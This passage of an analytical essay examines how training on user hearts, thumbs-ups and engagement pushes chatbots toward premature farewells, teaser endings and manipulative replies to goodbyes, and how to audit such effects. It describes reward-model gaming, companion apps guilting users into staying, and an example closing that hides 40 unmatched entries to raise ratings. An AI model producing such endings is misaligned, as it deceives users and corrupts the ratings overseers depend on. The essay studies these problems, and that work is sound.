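A warm farewell may please users enough to earn a heart. But users may also give a heart when they are finished, as thanks for help they received several turns earlier, and that may just be when the chatbot writes a farewell. The reward model would favor farewells in either case, because its training data shows only that farewells and hearts occur together. If the hearts are thanks for earlier help, the chatbot learned to write farewells that accompanied the hearts but did not earn them. A system that had learned only this association would be expected to say goodbye even to someone who has just said hello.

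Neither explanation requires the peak-end rule. Even if users remembered every turn and weighted them all equally, they would still have to press the heart at some point, and the end is a natural time to do it. A reward model trained on those hearts would then give endings more weight than the users did.

Meta could separate the explanations better by comparing only the last replies of conversations. If last replies that say goodbye get no more hearts than other last replies, the farewell probably has little effect of its own. To find out whether the new endings changed people's opinions, Meta would need to ask users of all three versions to rate the whole conversation and to say separately whether they got what they came for.

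### "Have a good night"

A second Meta team noticed the same pattern while developing AI characters that users can create and chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026, *CharacterFlywheel*). Users typically gave a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where phrases such as "thank you" and "have a good night" are common. The team calls this "ending bias". It was one of several reasons the team judged models of user reactions unsuitable as direct targets for reinforcement learning.

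They also found that users often skipped the thumbs-up when a character asked a clarifying question, then gave one to the concrete answer that followed. A model trained on these reactions favored long answers over clarifying questions. This could help explain why Meta's chatbots trained on heart reactions asked fewer questions, though those questions were mostly offers of further help. A clarifying question may make the final answer correct even when the user gives a thumbs-up only to the answer.

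Nie and colleagues' report confirms that the problem wasn't limited to hearts, but it gives no independent estimate of the problem's size. They don't say how strongly thumbs-ups clustered at the end of conversations, and both teams worked at the same company on similar products.

The team still used predicted thumbs-ups as an additional score for ranking several candidate replies, then took the top-ranked ones as training examples. This favors replies likely to get a thumbs-up less strongly than direct reinforcement learning does, but a reply with a warm closing may still rank above an equally useful one without it.

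The assistant may also repeat goodbyes because it imitates earlier turns. In one experiment, Nie and colleagues removed all emojis from replies before the reward model scored them, so using more could not increase the assistant's reward. The average number of emojis still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps. The researchers concluded that language models tend to copy the style of earlier turns and that training can strengthen this tendency. If the same applies to farewells, hearts may explain the first "Bye!" in the gibberish conversation, and imitation may explain some of the rest.

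### Rewards for keeping people talking

A company can also reward an assistant for keeping the conversation going. Nie and colleagues, whose stated goal was to increase engagement, tried several signals, including whether the user replied within ten minutes. Their most successful new versions raised their measures of how widely people used the characters by 8.8% and how much they used them by up to 19.4%. These gains came from many changes, including image generation, so they are not evidence about endings in particular. But if the target is another message from the user, a friendly goodbye would score very poorly because it gives the user little reason to reply.

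Some companion apps respond to goodbyes as we would expect from this incentive. De Freitas and colleagues tested six: PolyBuzz, Talkie, Replika, Character.ai, Chai and Flourish. They had a language model play the user, exchange four pairs of messages with the app's chatbot, and then send a goodbye. They did this 200 times for each app and classified the replies to the goodbye.

In the first five apps, 374 of 1,000 replies (37.4%) used emotional manipulation to keep the user from leaving. The share ranged from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. The chatbots complained that the user was leaving too soon, implied that they would suffer, or hinted at something the user would miss. A few described physically holding the user back. Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, produced no such replies. Including its 200 replies lowers the overall share to 31.2%.

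The audit does not establish why the apps behaved as they did. Most of the five companies earn money from subscriptions, purchases or advertising, which gives them a reason to want longer sessions. But a chatbot could also behave this way because it imitates clingy characters from fiction or follows a character description that a user wrote. Flourish differs from the other apps in many ways besides its incentives. To show that training on engagement caused the behavior, someone would have to vary the weight on engagement, as Han and colleagues varied the weight on hearts.

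De Freitas and colleagues tested whether such replies work. They had 1,161 people talk to a chatbot for 15 minutes, choose a goodbye message, and receive one of six randomly assigned replies. Participants could then leave or keep chatting for up to ten minutes. In a later study, 1,137 other people read a similar exchange and rated, from 0 to 100, how likely they would be to stop using the app.

| Reply to the goodbye | Further messages | Further seconds | Intention to stop using the app |
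|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
| Hints that it has one more thing to say | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |
| Grabs the user's arm | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |
| Demands an answer | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
| Complains that the user is leaving already | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
| Says it exists only for the user | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |

All five manipulative replies kept people longer than the neutral one. People stayed after the hint because they were curious, while anger helped explain why they sent more messages after every manipulative reply. Enjoyment didn't explain why people stayed longer. The hint worked equally well after five minutes of conversation and after fifteen.

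The researchers examined 250 conversations in which people had kept writing after a manipulative reply, and in 75.4% of them the person said again that they wanted to leave. A training system that rewards further messages would still count these conversations as successes, even when the person wrote "You can't stop me."

Hinting at one more thing is the hardest of these tactics for a company to detect with its usual measures. It produced the most extra messages, yet people who read such a hint were no more inclined to give up the app than people who read the neutral reply. But they only imagined using the app and saw a single exchange. Someone who gets such a hint every evening may grow tired of it.

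### Closing and continuing at once

Many companies collect both ratings and data on whether users continue the conversation, and these signals can push an assistant toward opposite kinds of ending. Nie and colleagues used predicted thumbs-ups and predicted continuation together to rank candidate replies. *What you reward is what you learn* (2026) compares rewards for a robot that talks to the public, including one for conversation closure.

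A simple score that combines the signals is

score = a × chance of a heart + b × chance that the user continues.

If a warm closing raised the chance of a heart from 0.1% to 0.2% but cut the chance of another message from 80% to 40%, its score would gain 0.001*a* and lose 0.4*b*, where *a* and *b* are the weights on hearts and further messages. The closing would score better only if *a* were more than 400 times *b*. Because hearts are so rare, the loss from fewer messages would usually outweigh the gain from more hearts.

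How developers prepare the data can change this balance. Because Han and colleagues had overrepresented hearts in the training examples, their reward model predicted an average heart probability of 2.2% for the baseline chatbot, about 22 times the real rate. If a closing doubles that prediction, *a* needs to be only about 18 times *b* for training to favor it. Overrepresenting a rare reaction could therefore turn an assistant that avoids goodbyes into one that overuses them, if nobody adjusted the weights afterward.

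Combining the two rewards doesn't necessarily produce sensible endings. The assistant could learn to use teasers on users who seem likely to continue and say goodbye to those who seem about to leave anyway. This would sometimes suit the user, but neither reward measures whether the user still needs help. If someone came to fix a printer, the assistant should let them go once it works and keep helping if it doesn't, however pleasant the last turn was.

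### Endings in deployed assistants in 2026

In March 2026, users complained that ChatGPT was ending its answers with teasers. In one example from MediaCat UK's *ChatGPT ramps up Chatbait*, a reply in a conversation about a haircut ended by mentioning a "very specific mistake" that stylists make and that can ruin the cut, without saying what it was. This is much like the companion chatbot's hint at one more thing, except that the user had not said goodbye.

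OpenAI updated GPT-5.3 in the middle of that month to reduce what it called "teaser-style phrasing". According to TechRound, the examples in OpenAI's release notes included "If you want…" and "You'll never believe…". TechRadar linked the change to a user backlash.

The episode shows that a widely used assistant can develop a recognizable style of ending that users dislike. It isn't evidence that training on ratings or engagement produced that style, because a company can get the same result from the system prompt, the standing instructions it gives a model before the user's first message. Changing those instructions could add or remove teasers overnight, without new training.

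The benchmark *EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) covers such endings more systematically by testing 26 models against a set of rules for social behavior. One rule forbids "engagement hooks", meaning tactics that prolong a conversation, encourage return visits or foster emotional dependence beyond what the user asked for. The test uses 969 opening messages, about a third of them written by real ChatGPT users and the rest rewritten from real messages.

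Across all nine rules, Grok 4.7 broke 13.8% of those that applied, GPT-6 Astra 19.2% and Claude Opus 5.5 28.6%. The openly available DeepSeek and Qwen models broke about 60%. The most common failures were not making clear that the model was an AI, offering it as a substitute for human relationships, and flattering the user. Hooks were less common.

These figures don't estimate how often the models misbehave in ordinary use, because Huang and colleagues kept only messages that had led at least one older model to break a rule, and checked each new model against the rules those older models had broken. Most of the test also concerns replies to opening messages. In a smaller test of 229 longer conversations, Grok 4.7 broke 20.1% of the applicable rules and GPT-6 Astra broke 24.0%, partly because the models had several chances to break each rule.

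The benchmark would also miss the main failure in Meta's experiment, because it has a rule against prolonging a conversation but none against ending one too soon. A chatbot that answered every greeting with a plain goodbye would be scored as using no engagement hooks.

Other assistants have also tried to end conversations too early. *Claude is telling users to go to sleep mid-session* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported in May that nobody, apparently including Anthropic, fully understood why Claude was doing this. The behavior resembles the early goodbyes of Meta's chatbots trained on heart reactions, but there is no evidence that user ratings caused it. To test this, Anthropic would have to compare otherwise identical versions of Claude trained with and without rewards based on user ratings.

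## When is a pleasant ending good service, and when is it manipulation?

A pleasant ending is good service if the user would still welcome it after learning why it was there and how well the task went. It is manipulation if it works only because the user doesn't know those things. Most friendly goodbyes pass this test, but those that hide a failure don't. Prolonging a colonoscopy to give it a milder ending is a harder case, because the doctor withholds information from patients for the sake of their health.

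### What a better memory is worth

People remember an experience for much longer than it lasted. A patient who remembers a colonoscopy as bearable dreads the next one less. Memories also guide choices, so someone who asks an assistant about a lump and comes away feeling foolish may not ask anyone the next time.

A gentler memory may also bring patients back for care they need. In the colonoscopy trial, the return rate was five percentage points higher with the extended ending, though the difference could be due to chance. If it is real, one more patient returns for every 20 given the extended ending. At up to three minutes each, those 20 endings add at most an hour of mild discomfort in total, which seems worthwhile if the extra examination catches a cancer early. But the other 19 patients would go through the added discomfort without any change in whether they came back.

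The case against engineered endings also rests on the fact that people use their memories to make decisions. A user who gets a wrong answer about a tax deduction but a charming goodbye may use the assistant again for next year's tax return. If a warmer goodbye raises ratings as much as better answers do, the company also can't tell from higher ratings whether its answers have improved.

The user also hasn't agreed to be influenced. Unlike people who buy tickets to a comedy show, people who want help with a spreadsheet haven't asked anyone to put them in a good mood, though they may not mind. A cheerful sign-off after good help makes the rating less informative but does the user almost no harm, which is a reason to improve the rating method rather than make the assistant colder.

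### Prolonging a procedure, principle by principle

Armitage examines whether doctors may prolong a painful procedure to improve patients' memory of it. He applies four common principles of medical ethics and the doctrine of double effect, which permits an act with a foreseeable bad effect under certain conditions.

Beneficence is the duty to act for the patient's good. Armitage thinks a longer procedure satisfies it, because patients become more likely to return and screening can catch disease early. He adds that a better memory of a colonoscopy might make people more willing to have other unpleasant examinations, but acknowledges there is no evidence for this. His argument relies on the trial's return rates, which are less clear than he suggests. The argument is weaker still for a chatbot, because doctors have medical reasons to want a patient back, while another conversation may or may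 not be good for the user.

Armitage finds the clearest problem with autonomy. Doctors don't have to explain everything, and they routinely don't say why patients shouldn't eat before surgery. But he argues that they should disclose whatever a patient is likely to find significant, and extra minutes of discomfort with no immediate clinical benefit surely qualify. Telling patients might weaken the effect, as it might with a placebo, but the trial didn't test this. Armitage concludes that prolonging the procedure secretly is unacceptably paternalistic. He also argues that it isn't a "nudge", because a nudge leaves people free to choose otherwise and patients can't refuse something they don't know about.

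By this standard, a friendly goodbye needs no special consent. Users can see it and ignore it, and ChatGPT users can adjust how warm the chatbot is, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026). But users can't see whether a company has tuned the goodbye to raise its ratings. Some would want to know that, and nearly all would want to know if the task had failed.

Non-maleficence, the duty to avoid harming patients, allows doctors to cause a small harm to prevent a larger one. But Armitage points out that patients differ in how much they mind a few more minutes of pain. A doctor can't find out without asking, which might spoil the effect. A closing message takes only seconds to read, so any serious harm comes from what the user does next. For example, a user who wrongly believes a calculation is correct won't check it before sending it to a client.

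The doctrine of double effect sets four conditions:

1. The act is not wrong in itself.
2. The person intends only the good effect and does not use the bad one as a means to it.
3. The good effect can't be achieved without the bad one.
4. The harm is not out of proportion to the good.

Armitage thinks a longer procedure probably meets the first condition, fails the second and third, and may or may not meet the fourth. He may be wrong about the second. The doctor wants the last minutes to be mild, and the plan should work at least as well if they don't hurt at all, so the pain looks more like a side effect of leaving the tube in than a means of improving the memory. But failing the third condition is enough to defeat this defense. There are other ways to encourage patients to return, and Armitage cites evidence that reducing the worst pain may improve memories more than softening the end.

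A message that hides a failure does worse on the second condition, because it raises the rating only while the user believes something false. It also fails the third condition whenever the assistant could have earned the user's goodwill honestly.

Justice concerns who gets the benefits and who bears the burdens. Armitage thinks longer procedures do well by this standard. A couple of extra minutes costs a clinic little, early treatment is usually cheaper, and better attendance would help most in groups that now attend least. AI ratings can harm people other than the rater, most of all those least able to check an assistant's work. When a company trains on ratings or uses them to choose between models, a user who gives five stars to an assistant that hid a failure makes it more likely that other people will get an assistant that hides failures.

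### Should moments or verdicts count?

Setting aside any later health benefits, whether a longer colonoscopy is good for the patient depends on what well-being is. If it is the sum of how each moment feels, the extra discomfort makes the patient slightly worse off, unless the better memory leads to enough pleasant moments later. If it depends on the patient's own judgment, the better memory is an improvement in itself.

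Kahneman took different positions on this over time. In *Objective Happiness* (1999), he proposed measuring happiness by how people feel from moment to moment, because their later judgments neglect duration and give too much weight to peaks and ends. One of his favorite examples was a man who was enjoying a recording of a symphony until a scratch near the end made a dreadful noise. The man said the noise had ruined the whole experience. Kahneman answered that it had ruined only the memory, since the man had already enjoyed the music.

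By the time he wrote *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011), Kahneman had changed his mind about how to define well-being. He had come to think that people's goals matter too much to be left out, even when pursuing them doesn't make the average moment more pleasant. But he also thought it would be a mistake to rely only on what people think of their lives, so he settled for a hybrid that also includes how they feel from moment to moment.

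In *Happiness by Design* (2014), the behavioral scientist Paul Dolan argues for judging happiness by moment-to-moment experience, including feelings of purpose as well as pleasure. He describes a friend who spent a whole dinner complaining about her boss, her colleagues and her commute, then said that of course she loved her job. Dolan thinks her daily experience is a better guide to how happy the job makes her than her overall verdict.

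The philosopher L. W. Sumner gives satisfaction judgments more authority. In *Welfare, Happiness, and Ethics* (1996), he argues that a person's life goes well when they are satisfied with it, provided that this satisfaction is informed and truly their own. A fact they don't know matters if learning it would change how they feel about their life.

Sumner was writing about whole lives, but his condition also works well for a single conversation. A user who is pleased only because the assistant hid a mistake does not have an informed opinion. It is harder to say whether patients who had the longer colonoscopy meet the condition, since some would be grateful to learn why it took longer and others would be angry.

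Counting moments usually leads to the same answer about a hidden mistake, because the user will feel bad when it comes to light. The exception is a harmless mistake that the user never discovers. The sum of moments then includes no loss, yet most people would still object to being fooled, which suggests that honesty matters for reasons other than how it makes people feel. The dispute over well-being therefore matters a lot for the colonoscopy but little for the closing message.

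### Three endings to the same failure

Suppose a user asks an assistant to merge two customer lists, and the assistant fails to match 40 of the 1,200 entries. The user scores the first four turns 6, 6, 8 and 6. The table shows three possible endings, with invented scores for the last turn. The predicted rating uses the earlier illustrative formula, which weights the mean at 0.6 and the peak and the end at 0.2 each.

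| Ending | Closing message | Last turn | Mean | Predicted rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest summary | "40 entries are still unmatched. They're on a separate sheet, and comparing phone numbers should settle most of them." | 4 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Warm admission | "I'm sorry, I couldn't match 40 of the entries. Thank you for being so patient with these messy lists!" | 5 | 6.2 | 6.3 |
| Warm concealment | "Your list is ready and it looks fantastic. Good luck with the mailing!" | 8 | 6.8 | 7.3 |

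Hiding the failure gets the highest rating even if users average the turns, because the user believes the job is done. Giving extra weight to the peak and the end increases its lead over the honest summary from 0.8 to 1.3 points. An assistant could therefore learn from users' ratings to hide failures even if the peak-end rule were false.

The warm admission is honest but less useful than the summary, because it doesn't tell the user where the 40 entries are or what to do about them. If it gets the higher rating, training on ratings would favor the apology over the next steps. The best ending would probably be the summary with a short apology.

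Three questions help to separate these cases. One is whether the ending would still work if the user knew the reason for it. An assistant that apologizes because the user spent an hour on the task can say so without weakening the apology. But if it praises the list to stop the user from asking about the missing entries, admitting this would defeat the purpose.

Another test is whether the user ends up with an accurate idea of what happened. Checking that each sentence is true isn't enough, because "Your list is ready" may be defensible if the user can open the file, but it still leads them to believe the list is complete. A warm admission could mislead in the same way if it buried the 40 entries under several lines of thanks.

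It also matters whose interest the ending serves. A company may benefit from any pleasant ending, just as a shop benefits from polite staff, so that benefit alone is not a reason to object. The concealment is different because it helps the company's ratings by working against the user's interest. But good intentions aren't enough. Armitage's objection still applies to a doctor who secretly prolongs a colonoscopy, even if the doctor is acting entirely in the patient's interest. A companion app that answers a goodbye by hinting at one more thing acts against the user's interest if the user really wants to leave, even if the hint is true.

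### What OpenAI asks of its models

AI companies have begun to publish rules on some of these questions. In the October 2025 version of its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave, OpenAI (2025) says they should not tell white lies or deliberately withhold information that would materially change what the user believes. In one example, a user who has cheated on their girlfriend asks whether she will ever forgive them. The model may be sympathetic, but it shouldn't say it is sure she will.

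The warm ending that conceals the failure would clearly break these rules. Another example suggests that OpenAI would judge an honest failure less harshly. For a difficult math problem, it treats apologizing for not finding a solution and offering to keep trying as a minor issue, but confidently giving a wrong solution as a violation.

The Model Spec also tells models not to flatter users or escalate emotional closeness. If a user is lonely, the model can offer to talk, but it shouldn't say that talking to them makes it so happy. It should never quit a conversation about mental health. A model that had learned to say goodbye too early, as Meta's did, could break that rule when a user most needed it to stay.

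OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes a commitment to optimize responses for the user's benefit and not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site". Someone still has to decide which extra time is beneficial. Several of the Model Spec's own examples of good replies end by offering more help, such as looking up analysts' reports for someone thinking of buying a stock. Users can see what they would get from such an offer and judge whether it is worth their time, whereas a teaser withholds that information.

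Companies that build products on OpenAI's models can override the rules against lying and flattery with an explicit instruction, although OpenAI's separate usage policies forbid some kinds of deception. They can't override the rule against undermining users' relationships with other people. A customer-service company therefore has more freedom to make its assistant less honest than to make its customers more attached, even though a hidden failure is probably the greater risk in customer service.

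OpenAI updated the Model Spec in December 2025 and August 2026. OpenAI says the changes mainly concerned teenagers, false premises and clarity about what a model can do.

Publishing a rule doesn't ensure that models follow it. *SpecEval* (2025) cites the flattering GPT-4o update of April 2025 as an example of the gap between OpenAI's specification and its models' behavior. Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, tested several OpenAI models on 596 prompts, with GPT-5 Thinking grading the replies, including its own. GPT-4o complied with the Model Spec 72% of the time, GPT-5 Thinking 89% and the later GPT-5.4 Thinking 87%. The prompts were short conversations covering 225 parts of the document, with fewer than three per part, so we can learn little from the results about how these models end a long conversation that has gone badly.

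## How can ratings be made less sensitive to endings and mood?

Companies can ask for ratings earlier or later, or ask narrower questions, and each change should weaken the influence of endings or mood. Most of the evidence comes from psychology, and nobody seems to have tested whether these changes work for ratings of AI assistants. But a company can measure the problem directly by removing closing messages at random and checking whether its ratings fall. Replacing users with automatic judges doesn't avoid the problem, because the order and tone of a text can affect their scores too.

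### Rating turns as they happen

If users rate each turn before seeing the next, the end of the conversation can't influence their earlier ratings. Software can then average the ratings, so the peak and the end get no extra weight. A cheerful last reply may still put the user in a good mood, but this affects only the rating of that reply.

Users choose when to give thumbs and hearts, and often do so at the end of a conversation. To reduce the ending's influence, the company would have to choose which replies to ask about, much as Scharbert and colleagues asked people how they felt at four or five random times a day. If an assistant asked for a rating after a random 5% of its replies, it would be as likely to ask about the first reply as the last. Long conversations would produce more ratings than short ones, but dividing each rating's weight by the number of turns in the conversation would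 correct for that. Some users would leave before rating the last reply, so the ending might count too little.

The questions would also interrupt people, and a conversation can have faults that no single turn reveals. *Catching One in Five* (2026) reports that automatic judges scoring one turn at a time missed errors that involve several turns, such as an agent silently changing a price. A user may do better because they remember the earlier price, but a rating of one reply gives them no obvious place to report the change.

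Smith and colleagues found that neither per-turn nor whole-conversation ratings were always better at distinguishing chatbots. When people chose between two chatbots' replies at every turn, a chatbot trained for conversation beat its less coherent base model in 93% of conversations, compared with 70% when people judged whole conversations. But comparing whole conversations worked slightly better for distinguishing a large model from a small one (56% compared with 49%). Collecting both kinds of rating is probably the best compromise, and a large gap between them would be a reason to examine how the conversations ended.

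### Asking again the next day

Delaying the rating should help because the last reply becomes harder to recall and the mood it created passes. Smith and colleagues cite psychology research from 1959 and 1984 in which recent information had more influence when people judged immediately. The experiments with word lists and food labels are consistent with this. The user may also know by the next day whether the advice was good.

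The main drawback of asking for ratings later is that people also forget the rest of the conversation. If forgetting halves the difference between the ratings of a good assistant and a bad one, and the ratings vary as much as before, the company needs four times as many ratings to detect the difference. Fewer people will also respond. If 1% of users leave a rating immediately and 0.2% do so the next day, the company needs five times as many conversations to get the same number of ratings. Those who do respond a day later may also be unusually pleased or angry.

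Asking the same user twice is risky because the first answer may fix their opinion, as it seems to have done in the garage-sale experiment. It would be better to ask a random half of users immediately and the other half the next day.

### Asking what happened

Mood affects answers to "Did the code run?" less than answers to "How was your chat?", because the user has a clear standard for answering the first question. In the study of everyday happiness, a more specific question also brought people's later answers closer to what they had reported at the time.

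Written comments may be another way to collect specific details. *The signal is the ceiling* (2026), a study of how well language models can predict survey ratings from comments, argues that rating scales prompt an overall judgment shaped by the peak, the end and the person's current feelings. On that account, comments should differ from ratings in a predictable direction, which could explain why fans who complain about practical problems still rate an experience highly. The argument is based on earlier psychology, and people can also leave the worst parts out of their comments.

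A charming last reply may still lead a user to say that the task succeeded when it didn't. Where possible, companies should check the result without asking the user, for example by running the code. *ToolTurns* (2026), a test of AI agents in long conversations, has a language model judge whether the agent fully resolved each of the user's requests, separately from the quality of the dialogue. Such checks work less well when the user wanted to talk through a breakup, since there may be no result to check.

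### Asking about mood

A company could ask users about their mood and statistically adjust satisfaction ratings for it. The timing of the question matters because the conversation itself affects any mood reported afterward. Suppose solving a problem raises the rating by 2 points directly and also improves the user's mood by 1 point, which raises the rating by another 0.3. Adjusting for mood reported afterward would remove the 0.3 points, even though they came from the assistant's help.

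Adjusting for the user's mood before the conversation is safer than adjusting for their mood afterward, because the conversation can't have caused the earlier mood. But the benefit is small: if the earlier mood correlates 0.3 with the rating, the adjustment removes 9% of the variance in ratings, so the company needs about 9% fewer ratings for the same precision. The adjustment also can't correct for a good mood created by the closing message, which is the bigger worry when comparing two assistants.

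Asking users about their mood before they give a rating might make them notice it and discount it. But in the 1983 weather experiment, drawing attention to the cause of a mood made a difference only when the mood was bad. If that result is right, the question wouldn't correct for the good mood left by a cheerful goodbye. It could even increase the mood's influence by bringing it to mind just before the rating.

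### An audit of closing messages

To find out how much an assistant's own closing messages add to its ratings, a company can remove some of them at random:

1. Mark the part of each reply that only thanks, praises or says goodbye to the user. Keep anything the user needs, such as a warning that 40 entries are still unmatched.
2. Randomly assign users to three groups. One sees the closing as written, one sees the reply without it, and one sees a neutral line of about the same length.
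3. Make the change after the assistant has finished writing, so that the help is the same in every group.
4. Ask every group the same rating question at the same moment, and count the users who don't answer.
5. Check the task results without relying on the user's opinion, for example by running tests or counting reopened support tickets.
6. Compare all conversations in which the assistant wrote a closing, whether or not the user saw it.

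The neutral line matters because a reply with no closing may seem abrupt. If ratings fall when the closing is removed but not when a neutral line replaces it, users were reacting more to the missing ending than to the lost warmth.

The closing can affect the task results even though it comes after the help. A user who reads that the list "looks fantastic" may not open the file, and so may miss gaps they might otherwise have found and asked the assistant to fix. The assistant also can't always tell which reply will be the last, so removing a goodbye may let the conversation continue. The company should record how often conversations continue when the goodbye is removed.

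If closings raise ratings but not task results, part of the assistant's rating doesn't reflect better help. That alone doesn't show that users overweight endings or that training taught the assistant to write such closings. To test the effect of training, the company would have to audit two versions that differ only in whether training rewarded user reactions. Suppose the version trained on reactions is rated 0.30 standard deviations higher than the other when users see the closings and 0.10 higher when they don't. Closings would then account for two thirds of its lead.

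### How many ratings the audit needs

The number of ratings per group is

n = 2(1.960 + 0.842)² / d²,

where *d* is the difference to detect, in standard deviations. The 1.960 comes from testing at the 5% level and the 0.842 from wanting an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. For a difference of 0.2, the formula gives 393 ratings per group, or 1,179 for all three groups. If star ratings have a standard deviation of 1.2, a difference of 0.2 standard deviations is about a quarter of a star.

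If 1% of users leave a rating, collecting 393 ratings takes 39,300 conversations. Several ratings from the same person provide less information than the same number from different people. With three ratings per user and a correlation of 0.3 between them, each group needs about 629 ratings instead of 393. Adjusting for a rating predicted from the conversation without its ending would reduce the 393 to about 295, if the prediction correlates 0.5 with the actual rating.

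Other measures need far more data:

| What the groups differ in | Difference to detect | Needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| Rating | 0.2 standard deviations | 393 ratings |
| Rating | 0.1 standard deviations | 1,570 ratings |
| Task success | 70% compared with 65% | About 1,370 checked tasks |
| Heart reactions | 0.10% compared with 0.11% | About 1.65 million replies |

An audit with 393 checked tasks per group could therefore easily miss a five-point drop in task success. Heart reactions are a poor measure for an audit, as the last row shows. With a million prompts for each version, Han and colleagues had only about a 60% chance of detecting a 10% increase in hearts, even if every prompt were independent.

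Comparing how much closings affect ratings of two versions of an assistant also takes more data. To detect a difference of 0.2 standard deviations between the two effects, the company needs about 785 ratings in each of four groups.

### Changing what training rewards

Developers can also remove closing messages from the text that the reward model scores, so that a farewell earns no reward. But users still saw the farewells before giving their ratings, so the reward model may instead reward features that tend to accompany farewells, such as exclamation marks or a lack of follow-up questions. The assistant might also learn to put its good wishes in the middle of a reply, where they wouldn't be removed. And this part of training would no longer discourage bad closings, such as one that hides a failure.

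Another option is to adjust for a reply's position in the conversation. Suppose conversations have ten turns, and users heart 0.5% of last replies and 0.05% of the others, regardless of content. If the assistant says goodbye only in last replies, goodbyes have a heart rate of 0.5%, more than five times the average, even though saying goodbye doesn't make users more likely to give a heart. Subtracting the average heart rate for each position from the label removes this false advantage.

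A reply is often the last one because it solved the problem, so adjusting ratings for being last would take away some of the credit it deserves. Adjusting for turn number can also hide a real decline. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Versus Human-Authored Responses in Role-Play Dialogues* (2025) found that people's ratings of model-written replies fell over the course of a dialogue. Subtracting each turn's average rating would make late replies look as good as early ones.

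Han and colleagues suggest, but did not test, rewarding predicted hearts only when the helpfulness score is high, instead of letting a high score on one make up for a low score on the other. The table uses invented scores to compare the two methods on a useful reply and a premature goodbye.

| Reply | Helpfulness | Predicted hearts | Weighted sum (0.7 and 0.3) | Hearts count only if helpfulness is at least 0.7 |
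|---|---|---|---|---|
| Useful answer | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.620 | 0.20 |
| Premature goodbye | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.635 | 0 |

The weighted sum rewards the goodbye more than the useful answer, and the threshold reverses that order. Above the threshold, however, being more helpful doesn't raise the reward, so the assistant could write barely adequate answers with very warm endings. A threshold that suits easy questions may also be too high for hard ones, which would then provide no signal. The threshold also depends on an accurate helpfulness score, and a reward model that can't check the file may give "Your list is ready" a high score.

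Developers could also train the reward model to ignore warmth. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, trained LLM judges on pairs where the worse answer had an appealing but irrelevant feature, such as an emotional tone or extra length. This reduced the judges' biases while largely preserving their ability to evaluate answers. If only the worse answers are warm, though, the reward model could learn to penalize warmth. Making some of the better answers warm too should prevent this.

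### Automatic judges and late turns

An automatic judge is a language model that scores another model's answers. Its scores aren't affected by a bad day, and it can read every turn just before scoring, so it won't forget earlier turns as a person might. It may still give some parts of a transcript more weight than others.

Developers sometimes ask for ratings that depend on the ending. *BoRP* (2026) instructs its judge to give a high score for a good ending and a low score for a bad one when a conversation fits several scores. This is reasonable if a "good ending" means that the problem was solved, but a judge could easily apply the rule to a pleasant goodbye.

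Most research on order concerns which of two answers the judge sees first. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, compared five judges from 2026 with two older ones. Swapping the answers changed at most 6% of the new judges' verdicts, beyond the changes that came from asking again, compared with 37% and 21% for the older two. *Judging the Judges* (2026) also found almost no effect of order in five judges.

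Prompt layout can bring the effect back. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), LLM judges read two summaries before the source article. When order decided the verdict, three of the four judges favored the later summary at least 3.5 times as often as the earlier one.

None of this is strong evidence about the effects of early and late turns within one conversation. Research on word order within a single text is more relevant. *On Psychology of AI* (2025) had models rate descriptions of people that listed the same adjectives in different orders. Gemini gave the higher rating to the description with the positive adjectives last in 59% of pairs, and to the one with them first in only 1.5%. ChatGPT and Claude showed the same pattern less often, usually giving both descriptions the same rating. However, a list of adjectives doesn't describe a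 sequence of events, and these models are now old.

In *LALM-as-a-Judge*, Ivry and Watanabe (2026) replaced one turn of a spoken dialogue with an unsafe one and had models rate the whole dialogue's safety from 0 to 1. For a small Llama model reading the transcripts, the drop in the score differed by 0.31 on average depending on whether the unsafe turn came first or last. For Qwen2-Audio, the difference was 0.03 when it read transcripts and 0.29 when it also heard the audio. These averages ignore the direction of the difference, so they show that position can matter a lot, but not that late turns matter more.

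A judge's earlier verdicts can also influence its later ones. In *AMEL*, Temkit (2026) asked 12 models a series of yes-or-no questions and found that a run of mostly "yes" or mostly "no" answers moved the next answer about five percentage points in the same direction. A judge that scores a conversation turn by turn should therefore see the earlier turns but not its own earlier scores.

### Automatic judges and a cheerful tone

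Language-model judges have become less sensitive to the order of two answers, but not to their emotional tone. Lukassen and colleagues tested judges on answers that GPT-4-Turbo had rewritten in a cheerful, sad, angry or fearful tone for CALM, an earlier benchmark. The judges from 2026 reacted to tone about as strongly as the older ones. The researchers also tested decision models, which return a probability for each possible verdict instead of writing text. When the better of two answers had an emotional tone, a typical decision model's accuracy fell from 99% to 42%.

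These judges seem to give emotional answers lower scores, whereas Meta's users gave more hearts to a cheerful chatbot. The judges still aren't a useful correction, because an assistant trained on their scores could become needlessly cold. The results also combine all four tones, so a cheerful tone alone may have a different effect. The rewriting may have made some answers less clear, in which case a lower score would be partly fair.

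Lukassen and colleagues point out that tone can shift the decision model's probability even when it never changes which answer wins. If a developer uses that probability as a reward, the shift also affects the assistant's training.

Nobody seems to have published a test that adds a warm closing to a whole transcript or moves the same pleasant turn from the middle to the end. *RankJudge* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is a useful model for one. It used generated pairs of conversations, with a single flaw planted in a known turn of one of them. A judge got credit only if it identified the worse conversation, the turn and the kind of flaw. Planting the same flaw early in some conversations and late in others would show whether judges give late turns more weight.

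The closing-message audit needs far fewer conversations with judges than with users, because a judge can score the same transcript with and without its closing. If the two scores correlate 0.8, detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations takes 79 transcripts. The judge should score the two versions in separate sessions so that neither score influences the other. If the closing changes the score but not the user's result, the simplest fix is to remove it before the judge reads the transcript.
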